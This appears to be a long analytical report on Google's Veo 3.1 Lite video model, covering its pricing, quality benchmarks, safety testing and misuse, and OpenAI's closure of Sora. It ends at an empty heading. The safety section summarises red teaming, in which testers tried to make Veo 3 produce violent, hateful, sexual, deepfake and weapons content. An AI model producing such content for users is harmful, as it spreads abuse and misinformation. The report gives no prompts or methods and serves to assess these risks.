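Chatbots do badly when they have to judge whether a video is AI-generated from its appearance rather than by searching for a watermark. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) summarizes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, showed clips from OpenAI's Sora to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. When the clips had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognize them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases. Gemini can search for Google's own watermark, but this did not help with Sora's clips.

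### The safety evaluation of Veo 3

Google's published safety testing for this family mostly covers Veo 3, the model Lite is based on. The Veo 3 technical report describes tests by the developers, tests by a separate team whose results inform the decision to release, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model break its rules. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the results.

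The developers used an automated classifier that looks at the prompt and the video together, because each can be harmless alone but offensive in combination. Google's example is a prompt about a pig paired with a video of a person from a marginalized group. The developers also tested the model, with its recommended filters on, using prompts designed to elicit violent, hateful and sexual content. The report concludes that Google's measures "effectively reduced" violations, but doesn't give the violation rate before or after they were applied.

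The separate team used its own prompts, which it kept from the developers. The prompts covered subjects including child sexual abuse, harassment, misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake footage of real people). The team found violations, and Google fixed "specific issues" before launch but did not publish what they were or how many remained.

To test for bias, the team generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions (2,240 in all) and sorted the people in them by apparent skin tone, age and gender. Veo 3 tended to show lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race. Google published only the direction of this skew, although the sample was large enough to give a useful percentage. A company that uses Lite to make hundreds of clips of "a doctor" or "a builder" from short prompts will reproduce the skew unless it specifies who should appear.

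Google also tested whether Veo 3 could contribute to more extreme dangers. Testers tried to make hacking lessons, viral videos that would raise money, training data for harmful robots, and footage of nuclear devices, explosives and missile attacks. The model's knowledge of physics and engineering was too limited to help much, and Google found little evidence of risk. However, image-to-video could produce "quite good" deepfakes, though they were worse than those from specialized tools and harder to control, especially in speech.

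Outside scrutiny seems to have narrowed from Veo 2 to Veo 3. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* lists evaluations by independent groups of experts. The Veo 3 card lists none, although it mentions external teams among the red teamers.

The Lite card has one sentence on safety, in which Google DeepMind reported no regression from Veo 3.1. Google has not published Veo 3.1's own rate of violations, so customers can't tell from this comparison how often either model produces something harmful. The card also doesn't state the number of prompts, the categories, the size of difference that would have counted as a regression, or whether the filters were on, which matters because strong filters could hide a difference between the models themselves. The same card gives figures for Lite's quality, from 1,000 text prompts and 646 image prompts, and Google DeepMind could have reported safety in the same form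 with one more line.

### Misleading and abusive clips made with Veo

The evidence from outside Google is about models older than Lite. Only one test of Veo comes close to being systematic. *AssurAI* (2025), which built Korean-language safety tests for generative AI, ran its prompts on Veo 2 and scored the results for safety. Extremely unsafe clips were rare. Veo 2 did worse on conversational and explanatory prompts than on single questions or prompts that set out rules.

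The study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Because Google allowed only ten generations a minute, the researchers ran each prompt once. They judged each clip by a single representative frame, which can show a weapon but not what someone does with it. The average scores exclude the prompts that Veo 2 blocked, so they describe the clips that got through, not the safety of the whole system. Veo 2 also produced no sound, and a fake news report depends heavily on the reporter's voice.

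In June 2025, journalists at *TIME* tested Veo 3 with prompts on sensitive subjects. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, minimal prompting produced a clip of a man with a rainbow badge taking envelopes from a ballot box and feeding them into a shredder. The article contrasts this with a passage in Veo 3's technical report, in which Google argues that small errors mark the model's videos as clearly fake and that its tendency to produce cinematic shots makes realistic coercive videos difficult. However, that passage comes from the tests for self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity. Google tested misinformation separately but published no figures that address *TIME*'s findings. The clips show that the filters let some election falsehoods through, but they don't show how often this happens.

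NewsGuard tested Google's image model Nano Banana Pro, not Veo, by asking it to illustrate 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025. The model produced all 30 images at the first attempt. Veo has its own filters, so the same result can't be assumed for it, but the test is a reason to doubt that Google's filters are built to recognize false news. They look for violence, hate and similar content, which a picture of a man at a ballot box doesn't contain.

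Other evidence comes from clips found in circulation. Annie Lab's *False* (2025) traced an eight-second video, supposedly from Mexico City, of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole as a television reporter looked on. It went viral in mid-June 2025, and some people took it for real news despite a visible Veo logo in the corner. 404 Media found a news-style video, also marked with the Veo logo, about police clearing a homeless camp in Washington, DC. It had 146,000 views, and 404 Media's reporter had to scroll past many approving comments to find anyone who pointed out that it was fake. A visible label evidently doesn't help people who don't look at it or don't know what "Veo" means.

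*Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, from the nonprofit watchdog Media Matters, documented TikTok videos with racist and antisemitic stereotypes, and others that showed cars running over protesters. Roth (2025) reported in *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok* that one video had 14.2 million views and that Media Matters attributed the videos to Veo 3 because of the mark in the corner. TikTok told The Verge that it had removed the accounts and had already banned many of them before the report came out, while Google did not immediately respond to The Verge. The view counts don't show what share of Veo's output was abusive, and a search that relies on the visible mark will miss any clip without one.

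Google's response to critics that June included the visible watermark on Veo's videos, according to Al Jazeera's *Google’s AI video tool amplifies fears of an increase in misinformation*. The pothole clip had both that watermark and SynthID, which helped the fact-checkers who looked for them, but by then the clip had already gone viral.

### What a lower price changes

Lite's low price matters more to someone who posts hundreds of clips and waits to see which spread than to someone who wants one convincing fake. An eight-second clip costs 40 cents at the starting rate, so $100 now buys 250. Price never did much to stop people from making a single fake, and the clips that fooled people in 2025 came from a more expensive model.

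Google has published nothing from which a customer could estimate how often the filters let through an unacceptable clip that nobody intended. If the rate were one in every 1,000 requests, an application that makes 10,000 clips a month would show its users ten such clips, and one that makes a million would show them 1,000. The real rate could be far lower. Lite's price is meant to make applications of the larger size affordable, and such an application may have no editor who watches the clips first.

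Under the account rules, a new user with a credit card gets ten clips a day, and Google knows whom it is billing. These rules are less effective when the prompt comes from a customer using another company's application. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* summarizes Google's usage policy, which forbids hateful, violent and misleading uses, but the company that runs the application is likely to notice a breach before Google does.

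Google also distributes Lite through its own products, and the *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) lists Flow and Workspace. For clips made through the API, the developer guide's entry on watermarking mentions only SynthID, not a visible logo. Someone who sees such a clip in another company's application may therefore see no mark showing that it was AI-generated, and would have to suspect that it was before thinking to check it with the SynthID detector.

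## What a clip costs, and the April 7 price cut

Google charges for Veo by the second of finished video, so a clip that takes six minutes to generate costs the same as one that takes 11 seconds. It lists no charge for the prompt or a supplied picture. The rate depends on the tier and the resolution. These are the Gemini API's prices per second, including sound:

| | Lite | Fast, until April 7, 2026 | Fast, from April 7, 2026 | Standard |
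|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 1080p | $0.08 | $0.15 | $0.12 | $0.40 |
| 4K | Not available | $0.35 | $0.30 | $0.60 |

The two sets of prices for Fast come from The Decoder's launch report, *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*. Android Authority gave Fast's old prices for 1080p and 4K, 15 and 35 cents, as the new ones. Google's price list still showed the rates in the table on October 11, 2026, eleven days before the earliest shutdown date for these models on the Gemini API. Google Cloud listed the same rates for its enterprise platform on November 30. That list still included prices for Veo 3, which Google had retired from the platform at the end of June, so a listed price doesn't prove that a model is still available.

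An eight-second clip at 720p costs 40 cents on Lite, 80 cents on Fast and $3.20 on Standard. At 1080p, the Lite price rises to 64 cents. Clips at that resolution must be at least eight seconds long, so a developer who needs only four seconds still pays 64 cents, compared with 20 cents at 720p.

Generating at 1080p instead of 720p adds 60% to the price on Lite, 20% on Fast and nothing on Standard. Lite is therefore cheapest relative to the other tiers at 720p.

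Google had made a larger cut the previous September. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reported that Veo 3 fell from 75 to 40 cents per second and Veo 3 Fast from 40 to 15. With Lite, the lowest price for Veo video with sound had dropped from 40 cents per second to five in under seven months. Google still listed Veo 2, which makes silent clips, at 35 cents per second in August 2026, seven times Lite's starting price.

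### Is Lite less than half the price of Fast?

In its launch post, Google put Lite at "less than 50% of the cost of Veo 3.1 Fast" and did not specify a resolution. Dividing Lite's price by Fast's gives:

| | March 31 to April 6, 2026 | From April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 720p | 33% | 50% |
| 1080p | 53% | 67% |

The claim that Lite costs less than half as much as Fast was true for one week, and only at 720p. At 1080p, Lite cost 8 cents and Fast cost 15. After Google cut Fast's price, Lite cost exactly half as much at 720p and two thirds as much at 1080p. The Decoder repeated the claim in its headline, although the table below it lists 1080p prices that contradict it.

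At launch, Google's price comparison was off by only half a cent per second at 1080p, and most readers would take it to refer to the starting price. The timing matters more, because Google announced the April 7 cut in the same post and so already knew the comparison would soon be out of date.

The cut took 33% off Fast's price at 720p, 20% at 1080p and 14% at 4K. A developer using Fast at 720p could save a third by waiting a week for the cut, or two thirds by switching to Lite immediately. The cut also made Fast cheaper relative to both Lite and Standard. Google left Standard's price unchanged, so at 720p Fast went from three eighths of Standard's price to a quarter.

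### Cheaper video without sound

The enterprise platform has a lower rate for silent clips. Google Cloud's list of November 30 gives these prices per second:

| | With sound | Without sound | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $0.03 | 40% |
| Lite, 1080p | $0.08 | $0.05 | 38% |
| Fast, 720p | $0.10 | $0.08 | 20% |
| Fast, 1080p | $0.12 | $0.10 | 17% |
| Fast, 4K | $0.30 | $0.25 | 17% |
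| Standard, 720p and 1080p | $0.40 | $0.20 | 50% |
| Standard, 4K | $0.60 | $0.40 | 33% |

For silent 720p video, Lite does cost less than half as much as Fast, at 37.5%. At 1080p it costs exactly half.

These discounts don't reliably show what Google spends to generate sound. If sound adds as few tokens in Veo as it does in LTX-2, it can't account for half the computation in a Standard clip. Google also charges 20 cents per second for sound on Standard, ten times the two cents it charges on Lite at 720p.

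Customers of the Gemini API can't get the silent rate. In *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that the API rejected the setting for turning sound off, with a message that only the enterprise platform supports it. The developer was making animated history videos with separate narration and discarded Veo's soundtrack. Google's software library can send requests to either service. In the thread *Veo 3 API*, a customer believed the requests were going to the enterprise platform but got an error message that the Gemini API doesn't support the setting. The program was most likely connecting to the wrong service.

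For looping animations on a website, which usually play muted, the enterprise platform could therefore cut the bill by 40%.

### The bill for 10,000 clips

Suppose an online shop wants an eight-second clip for each of 10,000 products and uses every clip it gets.

| | 720p with sound | 1080p with sound | 720p without sound, enterprise platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $4,000 | $6,400 | $2,400 |
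| Fast, before April 7 | $12,000 | $12,000 | – |
| Fast, from April 7 | $8,000 | $9,600 | $6,400 |
| Standard | $32,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 |

At 720p, choosing Lite over Fast saved $8,000 at launch and $4,000 a week later. Four-second clips would halve every figure in the 720p columns.

If an application charges users a flat $10 a month, each subscription covers 25 eight-second clips at 720p on Lite, 12 on Fast or three on Standard, before any other costs. A user who made one clip a week on Standard would cost more than the subscription brought in.

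Google lists no batch rate for any Veo model, though many of its text models have one, at half the usual price for customers who can wait for the results. A batch rate would suit the shop, which doesn't need its clips within minutes. Google's enterprise customers can get volume discounts, on terms that depend on their usage.

Generating a starting picture also adds to the cost. Google's developer guide shows how to make one with its image model Nano Banana 2 and then animate it with Veo. In August 2026, Google charged 6.7 cents for a picture at the model's 1K size (1,024 pixels square), which adds 17% to the cost of a 40-cent clip. Generating a last frame as well would double the added cost.

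Lite's saving is harder to use on longer videos. A two-minute 720p video on Lite takes 15 eight-second clips and costs $6, but the movement or sound may jump at any of the 14 joins. With Fast, a developer could start with an eight-second clip and extend it 16 times, which would cost $12 if Google bills each new second at the usual rate. The same length of video would cost $48 on Standard.

### The wrong label in AI Studio

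Some customers learned only from their bills that Lite was priced per second. In a spring 2026 thread, *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a user reported that AI Studio's model menu listed Lite's output price as $0.05 "per video", but that one eight-second clip had cost $0.40. Google thanked the user and promised to look into how the menu could "reflect the pricing better".

The Standard tier had the same problem. Another customer, in *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, had found it listed at a flat $0.40 per video in AI Studio and at $0.40 per second in the documentation. The customer was planning a high-volume application and asked which was right. The per-second price is correct, so an eight-second Standard clip costs $3.20.

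The mistake matters little to someone making one clip, but a shop that relied on the label to budget for 10,000 clips would have set aside $500 for a $4,000 bill. In a general note on its price list, Google also describes AI Studio as free to use, but the list has no free tier for Veo.

### Blocked and failed clips

Google doesn't charge for an attempt when the soundtrack is blocked, according to the Gemini API's error message. But the developer of the history videos found that blocked attempts still counted toward the limit of ten requests a day. Three in a row, for a scene of a man walking through a gate in the 1940s, used up 30% of that limit and produced no video. The developer was using Standard and Fast, but customers have reported the same daily limit for Lite.

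The rules for the enterprise platform are less clear. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return the code 200, the web's standard signal for success. That works for a text model, which answers at once, but a Veo request returns the code before the clip exists, so the code can't show whether a filter will later block the clip. Google Cloud also charges only for the input when it filters a response. If this rule covers Veo, a blocked clip is free, because Veo's input has no price.

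A customer asked in *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a thread on Google's forum for cloud developers, what Google charges when a filter blocks the prompt, the finished clip or only part of the output. The customer had found that the documentation didn't explain this. If filters blocked 500 of the shop's 10,000 clips and Google charged for them anyway, the shop would waste $200 on Lite or $1,600 on Standard.

Google may charge for generations that fail for technical reasons, but the evidence is weak. In *Google AI studio with Api key*, F1lou reported that Google seemed to be billing for failed Veo 3 generations, including some that had run for eight minutes or more. A forum representative referred F1lou to billing support, which had just referred F1lou to the forum. The report is one customer's reading of a bill for an older model. A developer can check by comparing the number of clips received with the number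 on the bill.

### The cost of a usable clip

Google does charge for clips that pass its filters but turn out badly. If a hand has six fingers or a chair turns the wrong way, the developer pays for that clip and for the next attempt. The average cost of a clip that someone can use is:

cost per usable clip = p × s ÷ a

Here p is the price per second, s is the clip's length in seconds, and a is the share of clips the developer accepts. If the developer accepts half of Lite's 40-cent clips, each accepted clip costs 80 cents. The calculation of a should exclude clips that Google blocks without charge.

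A more expensive model can therefore be cheaper to use if it produces fewer bad clips. Lite costs less than Fast per usable clip when:

p(Lite) × s ÷ a(Lite) < p(Fast) × s ÷ a(Fast)

The length is the same on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

a(Lite) > a(Fast) × p(Lite) ÷ p(Fast)

So Lite's acceptance rate has to be more than a certain fraction of the other model's. For video with sound, the fractions are:

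| Lite compared with | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, before April 7 | 1/3 | 8/15, or about 53% |
| Fast, from April 7 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Standard | 1/8 | 1/5 |

A developer who accepts 80% of Fast's clips at 720p but only 35% of Lite's would have paid $1.50 per usable clip on Fast and $1.14 on Lite before the cut. The cut lowered Fast's figure to $1.00 and left Lite's unchanged, making Lite the more expensive choice. At 1080p, the developer would have to accept more than 53% of Lite's clips for Lite to be cheaper.

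Even if every Fast clip were usable, a developer who accepts more than half of Lite's 720p clips, or more than two thirds of its 1080p clips, would pay less per usable clip with Lite. Compared with Standard at 720p, the threshold is one usable Lite clip in eight.

The formula leaves out the cost of checking the clips. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each clip adds 25 cents to every attempt with either model. An attempt at 720p then costs 65 cents on Lite and $1.05 on Fast, so Lite's acceptance rate has to be at least 62% of Fast's, instead of 50%, to match Fast's cost per accepted clip. Higher pay would raise this threshold further, because the model's price would be a smaller share of the total.

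Averages can also hide prompts that Lite can't handle at all. If it never gets two people shaking hands right, more attempts won't help, and the developer needs a better model for that scene, whatever it costs. A short trial with the application's real prompts would show both the average and the exceptions. In an application with no editor, users reject a clip by generating another, which the developer pays for, or by leaving.

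### Drafting on Lite and finishing on Standard

In *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability*, Gupta (2026) recommended Standard for final production cuts, Fast for ordinary production work, and Lite for high-volume applications and rapid iteration. A filmmaker could therefore work out a prompt on Lite, then run it on Standard for the final cut.

If a scene takes ten attempts, making them all as eight-second clips on Standard costs $32. Making ten drafts on Lite at 720p costs $4, and one final clip on Standard brings the total to $7.20. If the final version takes three tries on Standard, the total is $13.60. Drafting on Lite is cheaper overall unless the final version takes nine or more tries.

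Eight drafts on Lite cost as much as one clip on Standard, so drafting on Lite saves money if every eight drafts avoid more than one Standard attempt. The case for drafting is much weaker when the final clip will be made on Fast, because one Fast clip at 720p has cost only as much as two Lite drafts since April 7, down from three.

The plan's weakness is that Standard is a different model and won't reproduce the draft, even with the same seed. The filmmaker can reuse the prompt from Lite, but it may need changes to work on Standard. The filmmaker can keep more of the draft by giving Standard its first and last frames as the start and end of the new clip, though the movement between them will still be new.

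Upscaling, which raises the resolution of a finished clip, would keep the movement as well. Gupta announced a separate Veo tool, then in private preview, that upscales video from Veo, other AI models or cameras to 1080p or 4K. It could bring a Lite clip to 4K, which Lite can't produce itself, but it wouldn't correct errors such as a six-fingered hand. By November 30, Google Cloud listed video upscaling prices only under its newer Gemini Omni models, so the price of upscaling with Veo is unclear.

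Still pictures make even cheaper drafts. In August 2026, Google charged about 3.4 cents for a picture from Nano Banana 2 Lite, its low-cost image model, so one eight-second Veo 3.1 Lite clip cost as much as nearly 12 pictures. A developer can settle the composition, lighting and characters in stills, then pay for video only to test the motion.

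## How Lite compares with Fast in quality and speed

Lite saves money only if its clips are good enough to use, and at launch Google gave developers no figures on their quality. The Decoder noted in its launch report that Google hadn't specified any differences in quality between the three tiers. Google DeepMind published the first figures in Lite's model card on April 8, eight days after launch and a day after Fast's price cut took effect.

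### Google's own test

In Google DeepMind's side-by-side comparisons, Lite did slightly better than Fast on text prompts and slightly worse on image prompts. Raters preferred Lite's clip overall in 54.6% of comparisons across 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% across 646 image prompts.

Google DeepMind refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the method. The card describes head-to-head comparisons by human raters. In such a test, both models get the same prompt, and a person watches the two clips and picks the better one. Google reported Veo 3's results for overall preference and for how accurately the clips followed the prompt. Lite's "overall" figure presumably measures overall preference.

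Google tested Veo 3 on public prompt sets, using 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound from Meta's MovieGenBench, and 355 image-text pairs from VBench I2V. The tests of Lite used 1,000 text prompts and 646 image prompts, which don't exactly match either set. The text prompts could be MovieGenBench with three left out, but the image prompts must include some from outside VBench I2V.

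### How much could be chance?

A different sample of prompts would have given slightly different win rates. If each prompt produced one independent judgement and there were no ties, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

For text, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.546 × 0.454 ÷ 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points, where 0.546 is the win rate and 1,000 is the number of comparisons.

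| | Lite's win rate | Comparisons | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | 54.6% | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 51.5% to 57.7% |
| Image-to-video | 47.2% | 646 | ±3.8 points | 43.4% to 51.0% |

The whole interval for text is above 50%. If raters had no preference, a result this far from an even split would occur in only about four out of 1,000 tests, so Lite's small lead on text is probably real, at least for these prompts and raters. The interval for images includes 50%, so the test can't distinguish the two models there. They may still differ, since the interval is consistent with raters preferring Fast in as many as 56.6% of comparisons.

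The 7.4-point gap between the two results is also larger than chance would easily produce, since its margin of error is about 4.9 points. Relative to Fast, Lite did worse at generating video from images than from text.

Google DeepMind left out several details that could change these conclusions. The most important is how it handled ties, which can be common when two clips are similar. If it dropped them, Lite's lead on text would not be distinguishable from chance if fewer than about 450 of the 1,000 comparisons had a winner. If it instead counted each tie as not a win for Lite, Lite did better than the figures suggest, and it would have beaten Fast on images too if more than 5.6% of the image comparisons were ties.

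Google also didn't publish the number of raters. The formula treats every judgement as independent, but a small panel with similar tastes could push hundreds of them in the same direction. Google didn't give the resolution or say whether the raters listened to the sound either. A developer planning to pay for 1080p, where Lite's price advantage is smaller, can't tell whether the result applies at that resolution.

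A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Google has mixed incentives here. A good score for Lite helps sell Lite but makes Fast harder to justify at twice the price. Google DeepMind also published the image result, which doesn't help sell Lite.

### What independent voters preferred

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks video models by blind votes, in which people choose between two clips without knowing which models made them. It converts the votes into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning:

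Lite's expected win rate = 1 ÷ ( 1 + 10^((Fast's score − Lite's score) ÷ 400) )

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, as of around June 2026, and its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, as of around August, both include all three Veo 3.1 tiers. Models with equal scores each have an expected win rate of 50% against the other, and a model with a 100-point lead has an expected win rate of about 64%.

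| | Standard | Fast | Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, around June 2026 | 1,094 ± 9 | 1,089 ± 9 | 1,075 ± 10 |
| Image-to-video, around August 2026 | 1,085 ± 7 | 1,073 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 7 |

The more expensive models rank higher on both leaderboards, but the gaps are tiny. Lite's expected win rate against Fast is 48.0% for text-to-video and 49.3% for image-to-video. Standard costs five times as much as Lite at 1080p, but would beat it in only about 53% of text-to-video comparisons and 52% of image-to-video ones.

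If the margins are treated as independent, the combined interval is 46.1% to 49.9% for text, which just excludes an even split, and 48.0% to 50.6% for images, which includes one. On images, any difference is too small to establish in either Google's test or the leaderboard. On text, a different model comes out ahead in each, and their intervals don't overlap.

This could have several causes. The two tests used different prompts and different people. Artificial Analysis also calculates its scores from contests among all the models on a board, so Lite's score depends partly on how it did against models from other companies. Lite could beat Fast in direct contests and still score lower if it lost to the others more often than Fast did. Google could also have changed Lite, which was a preview, between April and June.

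The two results deserve roughly equal weight. Artificial Analysis has no stake in which Google model sells and counted 4,764 votes for Lite on its text leaderboard, while Google compared the two models directly. Viewers probably saw little difference between Lite and Fast on typical prompts. Lite did worse on images in Google's test but not on the leaderboards, so that result may reflect the prompts Google chose.

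*Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure Artificial Analysis was using later in 2026. Evaluators must play each clip for at least eight seconds, and Artificial Analysis asks them to wear headphones for video with sound. Software evens out the loudness so that louder clips don't have an advantage. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and Artificial Analysis discards all the votes from any session in which the evaluator fails these checks. The boards from June and August relied on "blind user votes", perhaps without all of these safeguards.

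Lite's scores were soon out of date. *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, published by Artificial Analysis around October, lists Standard at 1,028 and Fast at 1,017 but no longer includes Lite. The scores are lower because Artificial Analysis changed which model is fixed at 1,000, not because the Veo models got worse.

Arena (2026), another company that ranks models by blind votes, had apparently not added Lite to its leaderboard six weeks after the model's launch. The leaderboard had nine Google models on March 6, before Lite's release, and still had nine when Arena updated it on May 12. On March 6, Standard scored 1,381 and Fast 1,378 for 1080p clips with sound, with margins of error of about 15 points.

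Lite probably never received an Arena score. By December 1, Arena was also listing the models with the best score for their cost, and Lite wasn't among them. Standard's score had reached 1,364 by then, and a similar score at Lite's price of 40 or 64 cents per clip would have put Lite on that list. A poor score would also explain its absence, but the results from Artificial Analysis make that unlikely.

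Academic researchers have also tended to test the more expensive tiers. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific knowledge and reasoning in video, covers Standard, Fast and Gemini Omni Flash but not Lite. *RigidBench* (2026), which tests whether solid objects move as they should, compared Standard and Fast on the same 100 image-to-video examples and found that they scored within 7% of each other on seven of its ten measures. Both benchmarks date from August 2026, when Lite had been available for more than four months.

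### Why a cheaper model could match a dearer one

Google hasn't explained how Lite keeps up with Fast, so any explanation is an inference. But it wouldn't be unusual for a cheaper model to keep up with a more expensive one. On the two Artificial Analysis boards, Lightricks's LTX models appear in a cheaper "Fast" version and a more expensive "Pro" version, and the cheaper one scored higher in all five pairs, by 4 to 58 points. On Arena's December board, Google's Veo 3 Fast with sound ranked three places above Veo 3 with sound.

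Price is sometimes a better guide to quality. The 1080p versions of both Kling 3.0 models scored higher than the cheaper 720p versions on both boards, though in that case customers also pay for higher resolution.

Step distillation, which trains a model to finish in a few denoising steps, can cut costs without losing raters' votes. On the August image-to-video page from Artificial Analysis, the four-step version of the open model Cosmos3 scored 1,263 for silent video, and the ordinary version scored 1,244. A distilled model can produce less varied clips, as Shaul and colleagues found with Wan 2.1, but a rater who sees only one clip from each model can't notice this.

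Lite's later release is another possible reason. Lite came out more than five months after the first preview of Fast, and Google may have improved its training data or tuning in that time. Better training could let a smaller or quicker network match a larger one.

The prompts could also hide a difference, because a test made up mostly of easy ones would make Lite and Fast look closer than they are on hard ones. If both models can produce a good clip of a mountain lake at sunrise, raters' choices will split more or less evenly. Artificial Analysis had found that the best models handle simple requests well, so for its later boards it wrote prompts to separate them, with several people interacting or large, fast movements.

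### What an overall win rate leaves out

Two models can have similar overall scores but different strengths. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison, in which Kandinsky's developers tested their Pro model against Veo 3.1 Fast and reported wins and ties for each criterion. For text-to-video with sound, raters preferred Kandinsky's camera movement and found fewer visual flaws in its clips. They preferred Fast for following the prompt, sound quality and matching the sound to the picture. The two were close on overall visual quality, and most comparisons of realistic motion were ties.

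Google DeepMind gave no separate results for Lite's visuals and sound, so Lite could match Fast overall and still be worse at speech. An overall win rate near 50% wouldn't help a shop that wants silent product clips choose between them, because it would care most about visual flaws. It wouldn't help the maker of an app with talking characters either, who would care more about the sound.

Automated scores have the same problem, since a developer would choose a different model depending on which score a table lists first. In *RigidBench*, Alibaba's Wan 2.2 came first on how closely whole frames resembled the reference video. ByteDance's two Seedance models came last on that measure, but their objects followed the correct paths most closely.

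A win rate also doesn't measure the share of clips a developer would accept, and the cost of a usable clip depends on that share. Since April 7, a usable clip from Lite at 720p has been cheaper than one from Fast if Lite's acceptance rate is more than half of Fast's. Suppose a developer would accept 80% of Fast's clips and 40% of Lite's, so that a usable clip costs the same from either. If each model succeeds or fails independently, only Fast produces a good clip for 48% of prompts, and only Lite does for 8%. If raters always choose a good clip over a bad one and split evenly on the other 44%, Lite would win 30% of comparisons. Its win rates so far are all far higher, so Lite is very likely to be the cheaper choice on ordinary prompts.

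On hard prompts, a developer might accept 20% of Fast's clips and 10% of Lite's. The same calculation would still give Lite a win rate of 45%, because most pairs would be two bad clips. That is within the margin of error of Google's image test, so a developer whose scenes usually fail on Fast can't assume from these figures that Lite would fail only slightly more often.

### Is Lite as quick as Fast?

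Google claimed at launch that Lite is as quick as Fast but gave no timings, and Google DeepMind's model card has none either. Some companies that offer the model make stronger claims about its speed. AdGreetz's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Integration* calls Lite the fastest model in the Veo 3.1 family, which Google has never claimed, and gives no measurements.

Independent timings of Lite are hard to find. Artificial Analysis times text-to-video models every two hours, from sending the request to finishing the download, and publishes the median for the past three days. This method would be a good test of Google's claim because it includes time spent in a queue. However, Artificial Analysis times only silent video, and Lite always generates sound on the Gemini API. The two leaderboards with scores for Lite therefore have no timings for it.

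The closest speed figures come from the *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) by Magic Hour, a company that sells AI video generation. On April 6 it listed 43.8 seconds for Fast and 48.9 seconds for Standard, but did not include Lite. The figures are rough because Magic Hour defines speed as the approximate time "to the first image", an odd measure for a video, and doesn't give the clip length or resolution.

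If those numbers are roughly right, Fast saved only about five seconds, or 10%, compared with Standard. The gap was also small in the previous generation, with Veo 3 Fast taking 39.8 seconds and Veo 3 taking 42.4. Matching Fast's speed would then be a modest achievement for Lite, since Fast would differ from Standard more in price than in speed.

The news site Decrypt tried Lite and got an eight-second clip in under a minute, with a glitch in the lettering. The time is consistent with Google's claim, but this was a single trial. Waits for Veo also depend on demand, so the same request might have taken several times as long at a busier hour. The glitch is also hard to interpret without a Fast clip made from the same prompt. Anyone who needs readable text on a sign or a package would have to make that comparison several times before choosing Lite.

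## Why OpenAI closed Sora as Google cut prices

A week before Google released Lite, OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, its video generation model and app. Every leading AI company was short of chips that spring, so Google and OpenAI both had to decide how many to use for video.

### Six months from launch to closure

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and opened it to the public that December. On September 30, 2025, it announced a new version with sound in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), along with an app in which people could put themselves into short clips and share them. OpenAI thought Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", referring to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. An API for developers followed on October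 6, and an agreement with Disney on December 11.

OpenAI was still adding features to Sora in the two weeks before it announced the closure. TechInformed (2026) lists longer clips, 1080p output and extension for the API on March 12, 2026, and an editor for the app on March 19. On March 23, OpenAI published a guide called "Creating with Sora safely", according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*. It announced the closure the next day in a four-sentence post, which Fortune (2026) says came shortly after the Wall Street Journal reported the plan.

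OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, and scheduled the API to close on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. This gave app users about one month to leave and developers six. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring models, gives the September date for every version of Sora 2 and recommends no replacements. By November, OpenAI had removed Sora from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the API having closed on schedule.

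### What OpenAI said

OpenAI thanked users in its farewell post on X but didn't say why it was closing Sora. A spokesperson gave a reason in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), saying that as "we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora researchers would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics". World simulation means training a model to predict how a physical scene will change, for example where a cup will go if a robot's hand pushes it. A model has to learn some of this to generate convincing video, so OpenAI could continue the research without the product.

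Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the closure at more length in his first interview after it. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes him as saying "It's always about compute". He wanted to concentrate chips and staff on the next generation of models and on the agents they would run (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). He compared the decision to one OpenAI made at the time of GPT-3, when it stopped other projects that were going well to focus on language models. One of those projects was robotics, which the Sora team's research is now meant to support.

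None of these statements mentions losses, falling use or competition from other video models. Those explanations come from reporters and from outside data.

### What reporters found

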